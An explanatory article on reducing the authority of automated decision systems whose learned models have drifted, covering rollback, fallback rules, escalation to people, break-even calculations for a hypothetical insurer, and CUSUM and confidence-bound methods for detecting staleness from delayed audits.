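# Reducing the authority of automated decision systems when their models go stale: rollback, escalation and fallback

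## Stale models, residual monitors and the authority to decide

Automated decision systems are programs that act without a person approving each action. They pay or refuse insurance claims, block card payments, and open and close valves. Many of them depend on a learned model, a program that engineers have fitted to past cases to predict something about new ones, such as whether a claim is genuine. The predictions stay good as long as new cases resemble the old ones in relevant ways. Once prices, customers or fraudsters change, the predictions get worse, often with no outward sign, because the software runs as before.

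A model is stale when its predictions no longer match present conditions well enough for the decisions based on them. Engineers usually fix this by refreshing the model, which means retraining it on newer cases, recalibrating it (adjusting its probabilities until they again agree with observed frequencies) or replacing it. A refresh takes time and is sometimes impossible, but new cases keep arriving. In the meantime, operators can still change the system's authority, which is the set of actions it may take without a person's approval.

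*Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on operations research and automated systems, gives the general pattern. When monitoring shows that a system has left the conditions for which its designers validated it, rules written beforehand should narrow its permitted actions, switch it to more conservative policies or hand decisions to people. A rollback restores an earlier version of the model that engineers validated when it was in use. A fallback is a simpler or more conservative way of deciding, such as a fixed rule, that takes over from the model. Escalation passes a case, or control of the whole system, to a person. Designers can arrange these moves in authority levels, each with a predefined amount of authority and conditions for entering and leaving it. This allows graceful degradation, in which the system loses function in planned steps instead of failing all at once. The lowest level should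 be a safe state, in which the system can remain without causing serious harm, like a lift standing at a floor with its doors open.

Operators who reduce a system's authority will usually want to restore it, and three terms describe parts of that process. In shadow running, a model produces decisions that the operators record and score but do not carry out. A canary is a trial in which a new version handles a small share of live cases before it handles all of them. Hysteresis means making the condition for regaining authority stricter than the condition for keeping it, so the system does not repeatedly gain and lose authority.

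### Drift, corruption and late answers

Drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Let X be the inputs (the claim form, the photographs, the customer's history) and Y the correct answer (valid or not). Drift in the inputs is a change in P(X), the mix of cases, while P(Y | X), the chance of each answer given the inputs, stays the same. For example, an insurer that starts selling policies on the coast will see more storm damage, but a valid storm claim will look the same as before. Drift in the relation is a change in P(Y | X). If a ring of garages learns to write invoices that look honest, the same paperwork will be fraudulent more often than it used to be.

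Input drift is also called covariate, virtual or data drift, and drift in the relation between inputs and answers is called real drift or concept drift. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) adds label shift, a change in P(Y), the overall share of each answer, for example when fraudulent claims rise from one in fifty to one in twenty.

Data corruption differs from real drift because a fault in the data feed changes the model's inputs although the world has not changed. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) gives the example of an engineer who switches to a better maps service that returns distances in kilometres instead of miles, so every trip appears 60% longer. Sadeghian and colleagues describe adapting a model to corrupted data as an error rather than a repair, but a program that monitors only the error rate may not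 distinguish corruption from real drift.

People can also misdiagnose a failure. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at the internet company Cloudflare led to an outage of about three hours in its core traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file listing the inputs for Cloudflare's bot-detection model. On newer servers, the oversized file crashed the software that routes traffic. On older servers, the software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots by score would have turned away many real people. Because the query produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others, the network failed and recovered every few minutes, and the team at first suspected an attack. Retraining the model would not have helped, and the team fixed the problem by stopping the distribution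 of new files and restoring an old one.

Operators compare predictions with outcomes to detect problems of any kind. A residual is the difference between a model's prediction and the observed outcome. If a model estimates a repair at €900 and the invoice comes to €1,150, the residual is €250. If it gives a claim a 0.9 chance of being valid and the claim is false, the difference is 0.9. A residual monitor is a program that tracks these differences and raises an alarm when they grow or shift beyond a set limit.

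The monitor needs outcomes to measure the model's errors, and these often arrive late. Label delay is the time between a decision and when its correct answer, or label, becomes known. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this gap a blind period and puts it at days or weeks for card fraud and months to years for insurance claims. Some answers never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates simple delay from cases where the model's own decision determines which answers become known. Simple delay makes the estimate of the model's accuracy out of date, while selective answers bias it. For example, customers will complain if an insurer refuses a valid claim but not if it pays a false one, so a monitor that relies on complaints will never detect the wrongly paid claims. Checking a random sample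 of decisions avoids this bias but requires paying someone to check them.

### Why a refresh may be out of reach

Late answers delay retraining as well as the detection of a stale model, since a model can only learn from cases whose answers have arrived. A lender that wants to retrain on loans made under new economic conditions must wait to see who defaults, and *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) gives 6 or 12 months after the loan as typical times to check. Sadeghian and colleagues calculate the total delay. In their default settings, each answer arrives 800 cases late, and retraining may start once 70% of a window of 2,700 cases from after the change have answers. The earliest retraining therefore comes about 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 = 2,690 cases after the change began. Two trial stages for the new model, each with its own wait for answers,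 add 3,700 more. If conditions change again within those 6,390 cases, the new model may already be out of date when it goes into use.

After an abrupt change, there may be no useful data to retrain on yet. Practitioners interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) said they had to wait after COVID-19 began before retraining made sense, because the older data had become useless. According to the same study, even with new data, retraining won't restore accuracy if the inputs no longer carry information about the answer.

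Recent data may also be corrupt. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Meta, where many models retrain automatically every few hours or days. Suppose a new release of the Facebook app breaks the sound. The input that records whether a user has muted a video is wrong for everyone who updated, and a model retrained on that day's data learns from the wrong values. When engineers repair the sound, the model's performance drops again because it has adapted to the fault. Testing the new model on cases held back from training, the usual safeguard, offers little protection because those cases probably contain the same fault. Finding and fixing such a bug often takes engineers longer than the interval between retrainings. They can either block retraining until the data are clean, which lets the model in service go stale, or let retraining proceed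 and risk replacing that model with a broken one.

Even with good data, correcting a stale model takes time. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) puts the lag between detecting drift and deploying a corrected model at "hours to weeks", during which the firm must keep operating. Solozobov notes that banks are towards the slow end because they put new software through strict quality checks and manual validation before it goes live.

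Some devices are offline. A sorting machine on a fishing vessel might grade the catch with a model stored on board. If the catch changes mid-voyage and the ship has no usable connection, the machine can't receive a better model from shore until the ship docks.

The last obstacle is legal. In the United States, changes that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device generally require a new marketing submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which the law firm Knobbe Martens notes can delay improvements. A hospital may therefore have to keep waiting after it learns that its scan-reading software has drifted, even if the manufacturer has a better model ready. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned modifications and how it will validate them in its original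 submission, then make them without a new submission for each. This helps only with changes that were foreseen. The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, a system that has already passed a conformity assessment must go through a new one after a substantial modification.

### Changed, worse, and allowed

An alarm raises three questions: whether something has changed, whether the model is now worse, and what the system should be allowed to do in the meantime. These questions are easy to confuse, but they have different answers surprisingly often.

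Data often change without harming a model's predictions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the simplest case, an input that was random noise to begin with. If its values shift, a statistical test will correctly detect the change, but predictions should not suffer. Accuracy can even improve after a shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a model for tabular data on US census records from 1994, with men's records as the reference and women's records as the shifted data. Accuracy was 9.5 percentage points higher on the women's records, apparently because their incomes were easier to classify. The same paper labels a shift harmful only if accuracy on 1,280 cases falls by more than about 4.8 points, a drop that chance alone would produce at most one time in twenty. In the census example, an operator who reduced the model's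 authority solely because the data had changed would have restricted it when it was more accurate.

Harm without visible change is the more dangerous mismatch. Solozobov injected artificial drift into a set of about 590,000 card transactions and tried to detect it using only signals that don't require knowing the correct answers. Those signals caught drift in the inputs in every monitoring window. They missed a change in the relation between inputs and answers when the inputs stayed the same, because nothing the monitor measured had changed. Fraudsters try to produce this situation. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a model is still sound.

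Research on drift has mostly dealt with detecting it, and Solozobov cites a count of more than five hundred papers on the subject. Sadeghian and colleagues observe that this work and the parallel work on adapting models both assume, usually without saying so, that the response to drift is to update the model. Few papers discuss what the system may do until then. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* is one of the exceptions, in which Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) write that "alarms are not actions." When their controller finds signs of drift, it checks a small random sample of recent decisions and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound stays below a limit set in advance, the model continues to operate, perhaps with a correction that takes few resources. If the bound exceeds the limit, the system stops acting on unverified predictions, abstains or hands cases over,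 and moves towards rollback or retraining.

Sadeghian and colleagues also keep the questions apart. Their system retrains only when a detector has reported drift, enough answers are available, and the model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If drift appears but either of the other conditions fails, it raises an alert. The current model still serves every case during that alert, so its authority hasn't changed and exposure to its errors hasn't fallen. In their experiments on 13 data streams, policies that retrained readily did better when retraining was cheap. The more cautious system beat all its main rivals on only four streams, at higher retraining costs. Operators should probably just refresh the model when a sound refresh is quick and cheap, and reduce its authority when it isn't.

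### An invented claims system, and a water tank

A hypothetical insurer makes the trade-offs easier to calculate. It receives 1,100 claims a day. A learned model decides 1,000 of them and refers the other 100 to human reviewers, who can handle 200 a day. The model errs on 4% of its decisions when healthy and 10% when stale. Each wrong decision, whether it pays a false claim or refuses a valid one, costs €400. The insurer could replace the model with an existing fixed rule that errs on 7% of decisions. Refreshing the model takes 14 days.

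| Who or what decides the 1,000 claims | Error rate | Wrong decisions a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy model | 4% | 40 | €16,000 |
| Fixed rule | 7% | 70 | €28,000 |
| Stale model | 10% | 100 | €40,000 |

If the insurer leaves a stale model alone for the 14 days a refresh takes, the model costs it €336,000 more than a healthy one would have. The insurer cannot observe the error rate directly, because the correct answers to most claims emerge months later or never. To find errors sooner, a separate audit team checks 50 randomly chosen model decisions a day and reports the next day. On average, it finds two errors when the model is healthy and five when it is stale.

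The insurer can set a claim aside for a day, but some systems can't postpone a decision. Suppose a controller uses a learned model of demand to set the inflow valve of a town's water tank. Water keeps leaving the tank whatever the controller does, so keeping the valve at its current setting is also an action, and it may let the tank overflow or run dry if demand has changed.

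## Why reducing a model's authority can make a system safer, and when it does not

Taking authority away from a stale model does not make the model more accurate. It means that fewer of the model's wrong outputs become wrong actions. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from one decision as a product:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

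F is a failure of the system, such as scoring a false claim as genuine. H is harm, A is the degree of automation from 0 to 1, and S is the size of the loss. Refreshing the model lowers P(F), the chance of a failure. Reducing its authority lowers P(H | F, A), the chance that a failure leads to harm. Under the paper's assumptions, this equals the chance that the system carries out the failed output. In the paper's worked example, a hypothetical lender decides 1,000 applications a month, 3% of those decisions are failures, and each failure that does harm loses $50,000. If 85% of failures go through, the lender loses an average of $1,275,000 a month. If reviewers reduce that share to 15%, the average loss falls to $225,000, even though the model's failure rate is still 3%.

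The paper's real-world example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed misconfigured software in August 2012. The software traded without waiting for approval and lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before people stopped it. Errors in public benefits systems cause harm more slowly. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which catalogues disputes over algorithmic decisions, lists Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare debts and Michigan's MiDAS system for unemployment benefits. In each case, a system acted on its errors before anyone intervened, though none of these failures came from a model going stale.

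Srivastava and Sah assumed the 85% and 15% and left empirical tests to later work. Their proof also assigns zero loss to every decision in which no failed output causes harm. In practice, something else makes the decision and has its own errors, or the applicant waits. The safety argument therefore needs three premises:

1. The model's error is now higher than before, or unknown.
2. The alternative's error is known and does not rise from the same cause.
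3. The switch itself does little harm.

Even if all three are true, the alternative may still be worse than the stale model, so the operator also has to compare costs.

### Where the premises fail

As with the census records, changed conditions need not make a model worse. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of processor and memory use in 16 data series and found that accuracy mostly stayed level, with small fluctuations. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined a public set of card transactions in which 190 of 428 inputs had shifted by the second half, but found no consistent loss of performance. Other changes do great damage. Dasari also simulated changes in the relation between inputs and answers, using models that stayed fixed between retrainings. Accuracy after the change differed by 15 to 55 percentage points depending on the retraining policy. An operator who knows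 only that conditions have changed should therefore treat the model's error as uncertain rather than high.

Uncertainty is more dangerous when each action affects the next. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), a lecture on particle accelerators, warns that correcting a failure while a system keeps running can move it into an unknown state. The warning applies to the water tank, where an hour of wrong valve settings changes the water level at the start of the next hour. It applies less to insurance claims, which are mostly independent.

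The argument for reducing a model's authority fails when the cause that damaged the model also damages the alternative. If a ring of garages has learned to make fraudulent invoices look honest, a fixed rule that pays any claim with a complete invoice will fail along with the model. A corrupted data feed will give bad inputs to every program that reads it. An older version of the same model may share its weaknesses, so it needs its own comparison with the current version. Making a fallback independent requires separate design work.

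Human help can also deteriorate just when a system needs it, because a request that is sensible for one car may fail when a whole fleet makes it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit roughly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they occasionally asked remote staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reported that requests spiked, responses slowed and the delays added to congestion. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others,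 which is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent.

The switch itself can be dangerous even when the system is safe before and after it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) makes this point about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Its superconducting magnets store energy, so engineers must provide a controlled way to extract it when a magnet shuts down. Similarly, a claims system may have claims in progress when a fixed rule replaces its model. If the model has told a customer to go ahead with a repair and the rule refuses the claim the next day, the switch has created a new error.

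### The break-even for the claims system

Suppose the insurer believes that its model is stale with probability p. Keeping the model then costs an average of

€16,000 × (1 − p) + €40,000 × p = €16,000 + €24,000p

a day. The fixed rule costs €28,000 whether or not the model is stale. The two are equal when €24,000p = €12,000, or p = 0.5, so the insurer should switch when the probability of staleness exceeds one half. At p = 0.3, keeping the model costs €23,200 a day, and at p = 0.8 it costs €35,200.

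The same result follows from two quantities. Switching loses €12,000 a day if the model is healthy and saves €12,000 a day if it is stale. In general, the break-even probability is

p* = loss if healthy ÷ (loss if healthy + saving if stale)

Switching saves less when a premise is only partly true. Suppose the change that makes the model stale also raises the rule's error rate from 7% to 8.5%. The rule then costs €34,000 a day in the stale case, so switching saves only €6,000. If the rule's error rate rises to 10%, switching saves nothing and the insurer should not do it. Suppose instead that the rule is unaffected but the switch costs €33,600 in staff time and reversed decisions. Over a 14-day refresh, that comes to €2,400 a day, which adds to the loss and reduces the saving.

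| Assumption | Daily loss from switching if the model is healthy | Daily saving from switching if it is stale | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | €12,000 | €12,000 | 0.50 |
| Rule errs on 8.5% when the model is stale | €12,000 | €6,000 | 0.67 |
| Switch costs €33,600 once | €14,400 | €9,600 | 0.60 |
| Stale model risks a rare €3.6 million loss | €12,000 | €48,000 | 0.20 |

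The last row adds a rare catastrophe. It assumes that a stale model has a one in 100 chance each day of paying €3.6 million to an organised fraud that the rule would have blocked. This adds €36,000 to the expected daily cost of keeping a stale model. The insurer should now switch to the rule whenever the chance that the model is stale is above one in five, even if it thinks the model is probably healthy.

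The one-in-100 daily chance of such a fraud is hard to check. An audit of 50 decisions a day can estimate the ordinary error rate, but a stale model would run for 100 days on average before one such fraud occurred. The calculation also treats one loss of €3.6 million as equal to a hundred losses of €36,000, which is wrong if the large loss would bankrupt the company. Knight Capital nearly exhausted its capital in those 45 minutes, and another company later acquired it. An operator that could not survive the large loss has reason to switch even when the risk is below the calculated break-even.

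Irreversible actions also lower the break-even point, because finding the mistake later doesn't undo the harm. Suppose the model may also cancel the policies of customers it suspects of fraud, and some of them can't get insurance elsewhere. If a stale model's wrongful cancellations cost an extra €12,000 a day, switching to a rule that never cancels policies saves €24,000, and the break-even point falls to one third.

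The insurer could also leave the model in charge of claims and suspend only cancellations. Suppose this costs €600 a day in fraud by customers who should have lost their policies. The insurer then loses €600 a day if the model is healthy and saves €11,400 a day if it is stale, so it breaks even when the probability that the model is stale is €600 ÷ €12,000, or 5%. Restricting only the most damaging action can therefore make sense long before there is enough evidence to replace the model.

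### Systems that can stop and systems that must keep working

Switching a system off is the simplest way to remove its authority, but it's only safe if the thing under control can look after itself for a while. Safety engineers have terms for this, though they use them inconsistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, compared the definitions in use and proposed a common set. They define a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk, and classify what a system does after a given fault:

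- A *fail-safe* system stops performing its function and moves to a defined condition that keeps it in a safe state.
- A *fail-degraded* system continues to work safely but below its normal performance. An example is the limp-home mode of a car engine, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed.
- A *fail-operational* system continues to work safely at normal performance or better.
- A *fail-unsafe* system cannot maintain a safe state.

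Writers define "fail-operational" differently. According to Stolte and colleagues, the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz calls an application fail-operational if it maintains even a minimal level of service after a failure. An operator who reads the term in a supplier's documents should therefore ask how much service will remain.

Kopetz also points out that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, such as a car or a water tank, not of the computer. Shutting down the tank's controller doesn't make the tank safe, because something must still set the valve. The control system must therefore be at least fail-degraded. The claims system can fail safe for a day by setting claims aside. Over a 14-day refresh, however, 14,000 claims would accumulate, and the delay would harm people waiting to repair their houses.

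Stopping an automated car can put people in danger. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police blamed a system malfunction, and there were no reports of injuries at the time. A Chinese-language commentary, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026), says that the cars lost contact with remote servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" procedure that made them stop where they were, and that several rear-end collisions followed. This explanation is unconfirmed because Baidu had not commented on the cause when The Straits Times published *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. If it is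 correct, the procedure worked as designed and still put people in danger. Stolte and colleagues had warned that a car's minimal risk condition may exceed the accepted level of risk and therefore not be a safe state.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives similar examples for robots. Stopping immediately can be dangerous if a robot is balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object. Depending on the task, the safest response may be to put the object down, retreat slowly or hold still with less force.

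A component can fail safely without the whole system doing so. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering driven by two motors. If one motor develops a fault and stops applying force, that motor has failed safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the force needed, and fail-degraded if it supplies less force but can still steer safely. Likewise, the effect of disconnecting a stale model depends on what the rest of the system can do without it.

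These terms need care when applied to stale models, because Stolte and colleagues assume that faults are discrete and that the designers specified the system adequately. A model can go stale gradually while every component works as specified. They also attach each term to particular combinations of faults, and one uncovered combination invalidates the term for the whole system. The claim that a system "fails safe when the world changes" is therefore far too broad, but engineers can test a narrower claim, such as "fails safe when the data feed stops".

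### What to keep and what to give up

Graceful degradation requires ranking a system's functions. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst, 2023) describes a simple ranking for cars with several onboard computers. If a computer fails, the car restarts its critical programs, such as those for automated driving, on another computer and shuts down non-critical programs to make room. In a simulation with a balanced mix of programs, this cut the overhead of spare capacity by 80% compared with running duplicates all the time, without making the critical programs less reliable. The non-critical programs became less reliable because they could be shut down even when their own computer was working.

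*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024) defines the move formally. The system replaces its current requirement with a weaker one, meaning that any behaviour that satisfied the old requirement also satisfies the new one. It must also find actions that can meet the weaker requirement from its present state. For example, the tank's controller may normally have to keep the water between two limits and take in most of the water at night, when it is cheaper. After an alarm, the controller can drop the night-time requirement and keep the limits. If the tank is already nearly empty and the inflow is too small to refill it, it is too late for dropping the night-time requirement to keep the water within the limits.

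The formal definition leaves people to decide what matters most. A reasonable approach is to preserve functions whose loss would cause serious or irreversible harm, and to give up conveniences and savings first. But among its actions, the system should first lose authority over those that are hard to undo. The insurer might keep paying small, urgent claims promptly and withdraw automatic cancellations and refusals early. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposed system for allocating humanitarian aid, applies a similar rule at all times. It can rank households and build a queue for human review, but it may not reject anyone on its own.

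The authority a system keeps after a reduction needs explicit limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against treating a degraded mode as normal operation with lower performance. A robot that has lost a sensor should have a stated list of tasks it may still do, and an insurer's fallback rule should have a stated range of claims it may decide.

### Objections to reducing authority

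Leaving a stale model alone is often more reasonable than an alarm makes it seem. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed a fraud detector over four successive periods without retraining. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its fraud flags were correct with how much of the fraud it caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, but the best retrained model scored only 0.22 in the final period. Replacing the old model with a crude rule because its score had fallen by about a quarter could easily have made detection worse. In the claims system, a model whose error has risen by half, from 4% to 6%, is still better than the fixed rule at 7%. Operators should therefore compare a model with the alternative available now instead of with its own past performance.

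False alarms are another cost. In Dasari's calibration tests on the card transactions, a standard drift detector used up its retraining allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also notes that retraining may not help even when a change is detected. A false alarm that makes the insurer use the fixed rule for 14 days costs €168,000. If most alarms are false, the probability that the model is stale after an alarm may be below one half, and the insurer should keep using the model while it investigates. A mistaken reduction is easy to end early, and if audits find after four days that the model is not stale, the mistake has cost €48,000.

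If reductions end early, however, authority may pass back and forth. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that unclear shared control can leave each party expecting the other to act. It recommends recording who had control, when control changed and whether the recipient took over, and limiting repeated automatic attempts at recovery. Hysteresis reduces the switching but keeps the system in its fallback for longer, and after a false alarm each additional day costs the insurer another €12,000. Operators have to weigh that cost against the risk of confusion over who has control.

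The most serious objection is that a cautious system can harm the people it refuses or delays. *Beyond Explanation* lists a 2021 case involving fraud controls and mass lockouts at California's employment agency. Such controls can leave an honest claimant without money for rent, even if they look conservative to an agency worried about paying fraudsters. The same can happen in the claims system. Suppose 15 of the fixed rule's errors each day are refusals of people who urgently need the money. Each refusal does €400 of harm beyond the usual cost, and the model would have avoided this extra harm whether healthy or stale. Switching to the fixed rule now loses €18,000 a day if the model is healthy and saves only €6,000 if it is stale, so the break-even probability that the model is stale rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

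Part of the answer is a less harmful default, such as paying small claims provisionally or sending as many refusals to a person as reviewers have time to check. Delay can still do harm, because a household at the end of *AllotNet*'s queue may go without aid although no machine has rejected it. The insurer also has a financial reason to underestimate these harms, since it bears the cost of false payments while its customers bear much of the loss from wrongful refusals. A break-even point based only on the insurer's accounts will make refusing people look safer than it is.

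## Working out what an alarm means

The break-even calculation needs p, the probability that the model is stale. The insurer cannot observe p and has to estimate it from a daily audit and occasional alarms. An alarm should raise p less if the monitor often gives false alarms. It should also raise p less if other faults are likely, since a corrupt data feed or a faulty monitor can produce the same numbers as a stale model.

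### Adding up evidence from the audits

One day's audit of 50 decisions is weak evidence of whether a model is stale. A healthy model averages two errors a day and a stale one averages five, but the daily count varies by chance. An alarm set at four errors a day would go off about once a week with a healthy model and would miss a stale one on about one day in four.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, carries evidence over from one day to the next. A running score rises on bad days and falls on good ones, and the alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. To decide how much a day should add, the test compares the chance of that day's result under each hypothesis. Errors are rare, so the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, gives a good approximation. If the average is λ errors a day, the chance of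 finding x errors is

λ^x × e^(−λ) ÷ x!

Dividing the chance under "stale" (λ = 5) by the chance under "healthy" (λ = 2) gives the likelihood ratio:

(5^x × e^(−5)) ÷ (2^x × e^(−2)) = 2.5^x × e^(−3)

Each error found multiplies the odds that the model is stale by 2.5, and each day of auditing divides them by e³, or about 20. A day with five errors therefore makes staleness about 4.9 times more likely relative to health, and a day with two errors makes it about 3.2 times less likely. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and dividing by ln 2.5 makes one error worth one point. The day's contribution is then

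x − 3 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ x − 3.27

The figure 3.27 is the reference value. (The exact binomial formula gives 3.29, so the approximation does little harm.) The full rule is

score today = max(0, score yesterday + errors found − 3.27)

Without the floor at zero, months of good results would build up a large negative score, and a stale model would have to cancel it before the alarm could go off. Here is an invented week in which the model goes stale on day 4 and the threshold is 6:

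| Day | Errors found | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.27 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.73 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1 | −2.27 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | +1.73 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4 | +0.73 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | +2.73 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 5 | +1.73 | 6.9 (alarm) |

The last day with a score of zero also indicates roughly when the trouble began. Here that was day 3, so engineers should look for changes around day 4.

When the model is stale, the score rises by 5 − 3.27 = 1.73 points a day on average, so it reaches the threshold of 6 after about 6 ÷ 1.73 = 3.5 days. This estimate is slightly too short, because the score usually jumps past 6 instead of landing on it. The audit team reports a day late, which brings the total to about 4.5 days. Switching to the fixed rule saves €12,000 a day when the model is stale, so the delay costs the insurer about €54,000.

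While the model is healthy, false alarms are at least 244 days apart on average. This bound comes from dividing the score's history into runs. A run starts with the score at zero and ends when the score either returns to zero or passes 6, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5⁶, or about 244. In a healthy model, the average likelihood ratio at the end of a run is exactly 1, and the ratio is never negative. At most one run in 244 can therefore reach a ratio of 244, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. Each run lasts at least a day, so the average gap is at least 244 days. The true gap is several times longer, partly because the score usually overshoots the threshold.

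Raising the threshold by one point multiplies the guaranteed minimum gap between false alarms by 2.5 and adds about 0.6 days to the delay. At a threshold of 8, false alarms would be at least 1,526 days apart, and a stale model would run for about 4.6 days before the score reached the threshold. This is a good trade-off for the insurer, but it might not be for an operator that could suffer catastrophic losses during the extra delay.

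Designers tune a CUSUM to detect a change of a particular size. The reference value of 3.27 errors in 50 is an error rate of about 6.5%, and below that rate the score tends to fall. A model whose error rate rose from 4% to 6% could therefore run for a long time without an alarm. The missed alarm does little harm here, because the fallback, a fixed rule, would do worse. An insurer with a better fallback would want a lower reference value.

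The value of p after an alarm also depends on how often models go stale. Suppose the insurer's model goes stale once every two years on average. If false alarms came every 244 days, the worst rate the guarantee allows, there would be three for each true alarm, and the probability of staleness after an alarm would be 25%. That is too low to justify switching to the fixed rule, which breaks even at 50%, but well above the 5% that justifies suspending automatic cancellations. The real probability would be higher because false alarms are rarer than the guarantee implies. The insurer can estimate it by recording how past alarms turned out.

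### No alarm does not prove safety

Suppose three quiet days produce six errors in 150 audited decisions. The observed error rate is 4% and the score is at zero. The true error rate could still be much higher, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on how much. For n randomly chosen decisions, the true rate is below

observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

except with probability at most δ. Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% bound when δ = 0.05. With n = 150, the added margin is √(3.00 ÷ 300), or about 10 percentage points. The insurer can only conclude that the error rate is below 14%, a range that includes the 10% of a stale model.

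To show that a model with an observed error rate of 4% errs on less than 8% of decisions, the insurer needs a margin of at most 4 points. That requires n = 3.00 ÷ (2 × 0.04²), or about 937 decisions, which take the audit team 19 days. The CUSUM detects a stale model much faster because it only distinguishes between two error rates named in advance. If there are no alarms, the insurer can conclude only that the evidence does not favour staleness, which is much weaker than a proven limit on the error rate.

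Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any loss between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution. An exact binomial bound, which applies only to counts of right and wrong, gives a limit just under 8% for six errors in 150. With that bound, the insurer could make its case after three days, but a seventh error would push the limit above 8%. Both bounds require a random sample and describe the average error rate over the audit period, so 18 good days can hide the fact that the model went stale yesterday.

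Repeated checking also raises the chance of error. A 95% bound may be wrong 5% of the time, and an insurer that calculates a new one every morning risks an error each time. With a separate sample on each of 14 days, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Adding each day's audits to the same growing sample reduces this figure but leaves it above 5%. The danger is greatest if the insurer stops checking on the first day that the result looks good, because it will tend to stop on a lucky day.

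An anytime-valid bound solves this by holding on every day at once, with a total chance of error of 5%, but its margin is wider. One simple construction allows a chance of error of 5% ÷ (t × (t + 1)) on day t, and these chances never add up to more than 5%, however long the audits continue. The margin is 13.5 points instead of 10 after three days, and 6.9 points instead of 4 after 19 days. It takes 73 days to get down to 4 points. Tighter constructions exist. The error limit in the controller that Lamaakal and colleagues designed is an anytime-valid bound. The insurer can also avoid the wider margin by committing in advance to a single check on day 19.

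### Looking for harm without correct answers

Proof of safety would take 19 days, longer than the 14-day refresh, so it would arrive after the new model. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of harm that can be detected with few or no correct answers.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models. They train the last layer of a neural network so that it yields many slightly different versions of the model, all consistent with the training data. The versions mostly agree on familiar cases. The monitor takes a batch of new cases, finds the version that disagrees most often with the main model, and compares its disagreement rate with rates recorded on healthy data. It raises an alarm if the new rate is above, say, 90% of the healthy ones, so about 10% of batches trigger a false alarm when nothing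 has changed.

The method relies on disagreement rising when accuracy falls and staying low otherwise, and it has been proved to work only under assumptions about how the data change. In the paper's tests on three datasets where a change was known to have harmed the model, batches of 50 cases triggered the alarm 69% of the time for heart disease records from other hospitals, 74% for a newer set of photographs and 99% for tissue slides. The heart disease result varied widely between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. A simpler test of whether the data had changed at all caught 98% of the heart disease batches, but such tests also react to harmless changes.

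The hospital experiment is closer to what an operator would face. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then tracked its performance in half-year periods. Performance hardly fell, and their monitor raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance dropped and the monitor raised alarms, as did all the rival methods.

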